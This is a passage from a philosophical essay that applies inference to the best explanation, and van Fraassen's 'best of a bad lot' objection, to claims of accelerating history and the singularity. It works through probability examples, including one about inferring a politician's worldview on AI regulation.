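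One way to avoid these objections is to claim less. *Big History* compares the modern origin story to a map, which simplifies the world to help people navigate it rather than to picture it. Such a map doesn't have to contain a true law, but without one nobody can use it to calculate when the next turning point will come.

### The best of a bad lot

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen raises an objection to inference to the best explanation that applies in every field. We can only choose among hypotheses that somebody has thought of, and the best of them may be the best of a bad lot. To believe the best one, we also need a reason to think that the truth is probably among them.

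Suppose that researchers consider three hypotheses and think the truth is as likely to be on their list as off it.

| Hypothesis | Probability if the truth is on the list | Overall probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 35% |
| B | 20% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 5% |
| Something nobody has proposed | – | 50% |

A is still much more probable than B or C, but it is probably false. For A to have an overall probability of 50%, the chance that the truth is on the list would have to be at least 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%.

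Lists of accelerating milestones show how easily a set of candidate explanations can be too small. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber noticed that the time between breakthroughs in computing seems to halve with each one. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623, Charles Babbage's programmable design from the 1830s, the theory of computation and the first working program-controlled computers from 1931 to 1941, and the World Wide Web from 1990. The gaps are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years. If they kept halving, the next breakthrough would have been due in 2015, and the series would converge by about 2040.

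This pattern depends on which events are listed. Schmidhuber left out the transistor because he regarded improvements in switches as predictable and incremental. Modis includes it, in a group with nuclear energy and DNA. If we add the transistor (1947) to Schmidhuber's list and use 1834 and 1936 as the middle dates, the gaps become 211, 102, 11 and 43 years, and they no longer halve.

Schmidhuber himself raised a rival explanation in *2006* (2007). He suggested that people and history books may give equal space to longer stretches of time the further back they go, so that important events always seem to come faster towards the present. He thought this might be why there have always been plenty of prophets announcing that the end is near.

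A simple model shows that this would be enough. Suppose important events happen at a constant rate of r per year, and that an event t years ago has a chance of k/t of getting onto the list (for events old enough that k/t is below 1). The expected number of listed events between a and b years ago is then

r × k × ln(b/a)

The number of listed events from between a and b years ago depends only on the ratio of b to a, so the list will contain as many events from between 50 and 100 years ago as from between 5,000 and 10,000 years ago. If r × k is 3, there will be about two events for each doubling of distance into the past. The list shows exponential acceleration even though nothing in the model accelerates.

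Modis tries to reduce personal bias by pooling 128 milestones, mostly from four lists, and groups those since the domestication of fire into 14 clusters. The lists come from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the biochemist Paul Boyer, Modis with a colleague, and ChatGPT, whose list Modis checked and edited. Pooling reduces the effect of one person's quirks much more than the effect of a bias that everyone shares. ChatGPT isn't an independent source, because it learned from texts that people wrote, so the case resembles the second class of facts that only repeats the first.

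The way Modis measures complexity makes this more serious. He assumes that all 14 clusters are equally important and defines importance as the complexity added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. It follows that

complexity added = importance / time to the next milestone

By definition, a milestone followed by a 20-year gap adds 100 times as much complexity as one followed by a 2,000-year gap. If recent events are over-represented, the complexity curve will rise for that reason alone. His curve fits the data very well (R² = 0.985), but we can't use a good fit to determine whether change accelerated or older events were forgotten.

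Forecasts are a better test, though someone still has to decide what counts as a milestone. In a 2002 study, Modis predicted the next milestone for around 2033. He now dates it to 2023, with the emergence of AI. On the new curve, the following milestone falls between 2050 and 2052.

Older lists could help distinguish the two explanations. If a law governs history, lists from 1800, 1900 and 2000 should all converge on about the same date. If the pattern comes from memory, each list should converge on a date soon after it was written.

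### Defending the best explanation

The philosopher Peter Lipton, author of *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), answered van Fraassen in a 1993 paper. In his argument, van Fraassen grants that scientists can rank hypotheses reliably and doubts only that the truth is among them. Lipton replied that these two positions are inconsistent. Scientists rank hypotheses using background theories, so their rankings are reliable only if those theories are mostly true. The background theories were themselves once the best available explanations, so if scientists rank reliably, the truth must often have been among the hypotheses they considered before. Lipton also held that the best explanation must be good enough to accept, so scientists can draw no conclusion when all the candidates are poor.

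Stathis Psillos, another defender, argued that van Fraassen faces the same difficulty. Van Fraassen thinks we can accept a theory as correct about everything observable without believing the rest, but the theory that is correct about everything observable could also be missing from the list.

Lipton's reply is strong where background theories have passed many tests. A doctor who diagnoses measles relies on well-tested virology. Anyone who ranks explanations of cosmic acceleration can rely on equally good methods for dating rocks and fossils, but has no tested theory for judging whether the printing press was as important as the domestication of fire. There is also only one history to study. So a person can accept Lipton's reply in general and still doubt that it is enough to defend the law of accelerating returns.

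Peirce's weaker version avoids the objection, because a hypothesis can be worth testing even if it has only a 35% chance of being true, or a 5% chance if the test requires few resources. Kitcher took a similar position in 1999, when he treated unification as an ideal that guides research, without assuming that the world will turn out to be unified.

### Two alternatives

Some writers on the singularity think both ways of unifying knowledge leave out the people who do the unifying. Last (2018), in *Cosmic Evolutionary Philosophy and a Dialectical Approach to Technological Singularity*, starts from cosmic evolution, as Chaisson does, but argues that observers and their ideas help make the whole they are trying to describe. His approach is dialectical, meaning it looks for opposed sides that change each other. In his terms, an idea begins as an abstraction (the imaginary), people act on it (the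 symbolic), and something concrete results (the real).

One of Last's examples is Kurzweil, whose claims about immortality arose against a background of fear of death. The claims inspired organized efforts to build AI, and those efforts may change the conditions of human life. A theory of history that treats Kurzweil's book only as a forecast leaves out this effect. Similarly, Last argues that even if physicists succeed in finding a grand unified theory, it would not account for the desires and conflicts of the people who produced it.

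Last is right that theories about the future can alter it, much as Hacking's labels alter the people they describe. But the approach doesn't predict what will happen. Nearly any outcome could result from opposed sides changing each other, so it is hard to think of an observation that would count against the approach. By Kitcher's standard, the pattern isn't very stringent.

In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) want to preserve variety. They define a worldview as a perspective on oneself, others, society and the cosmos, with three planes: facts, personal experience and what people agree on. In the future they hope for, people, machines and mixed organizations hold many different worldviews. These worldviews are modular, so their holders can replace parts, and open, so even rival worldviews can interact. Temporary coalitions, which work rather like open-source software projects,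 take over from fixed hierarchies such as nation states.

They also replace the singularity with a long process, which they call intelligence expansion. It began about 2.5 million years ago with the first tools. Better models of the world let people change their surroundings more, and the changed surroundings required better models. Farming, for instance, allowed settlements to grow, and larger settlements needed storage, weather forecasts and ways of managing waste.

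Veitas and Weinbaum are pluralists about how agents should see the world, but this account explains history by a single process. Their conclusion also depends on a future of abundance, in which agents no longer have to compete for resources. If electricity and land remain scarce, agents with incompatible worldviews will still have a reason to fight.

Weinbaum and Veitas later extended the idea to minds in their work on "open-ended intelligence". They see intelligence as a system that keeps reorganizing itself along with its environment and can outgrow its earlier aims. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, contrasts this view with Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that maximizes a reward, and concludes that the dangers of reward-maximizing AI are not dangers of AI in general. This follows only if developers build open-ended AI instead, and such an AI might also outgrow good aims.

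### One person's hidden worldview

People use abduction on a much smaller scale whenever they infer a worldview from what somebody says. Field inferred two worldviews from the answers of about a hundred experts, which provide far more evidence than one person's remarks.

Suppose Lena, a politician, says governments should limit the size of AI models. A journalist considers two explanations and initially finds them equally likely. Lena may fear that AI will escape human control, or she may fear the power of large companies. The journalist guesses that 80% of politicians with the first fear would support a limit, and 40% of those with the second. The statement therefore raises the probability of the first explanation to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%.

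Then Lena says that companies should let everyone download their models. The journalist thinks that 10% of those who fear a loss of control would say this, and 60% of those who fear corporate power. If the two statements are independent within each group, the journalist now compares 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 with 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The probability that Lena fears corporate power has risen to 75%.

The fear of corporate power is still only the better of two explanations. Lena may instead have written both statements to please voters, or copied them from her party's programme. If the journalist thinks there is a 40% chance that neither of the two explanations is right, the fear of corporate power has a probability of 0.6 × 75% = 45%.

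Veitas and Weinbaum write that a worldview can contain contradictions and that people may be only partly aware of their own worldview. An inconsistent statement therefore doesn't show that Lena has no worldview. But if the journalist can explain every inconsistency as part of a hidden worldview, nothing Lena says could count against the hypothesis.

The journalist can ask Lena questions, which no one can do with 14 billion years of cosmic history. If Lena fears corporate power, she should be willing to drop the limit for models that a public university builds and controls, but if she fears that AI will escape control, she should want to keep it. The journalist can write down a prediction and then ask her.
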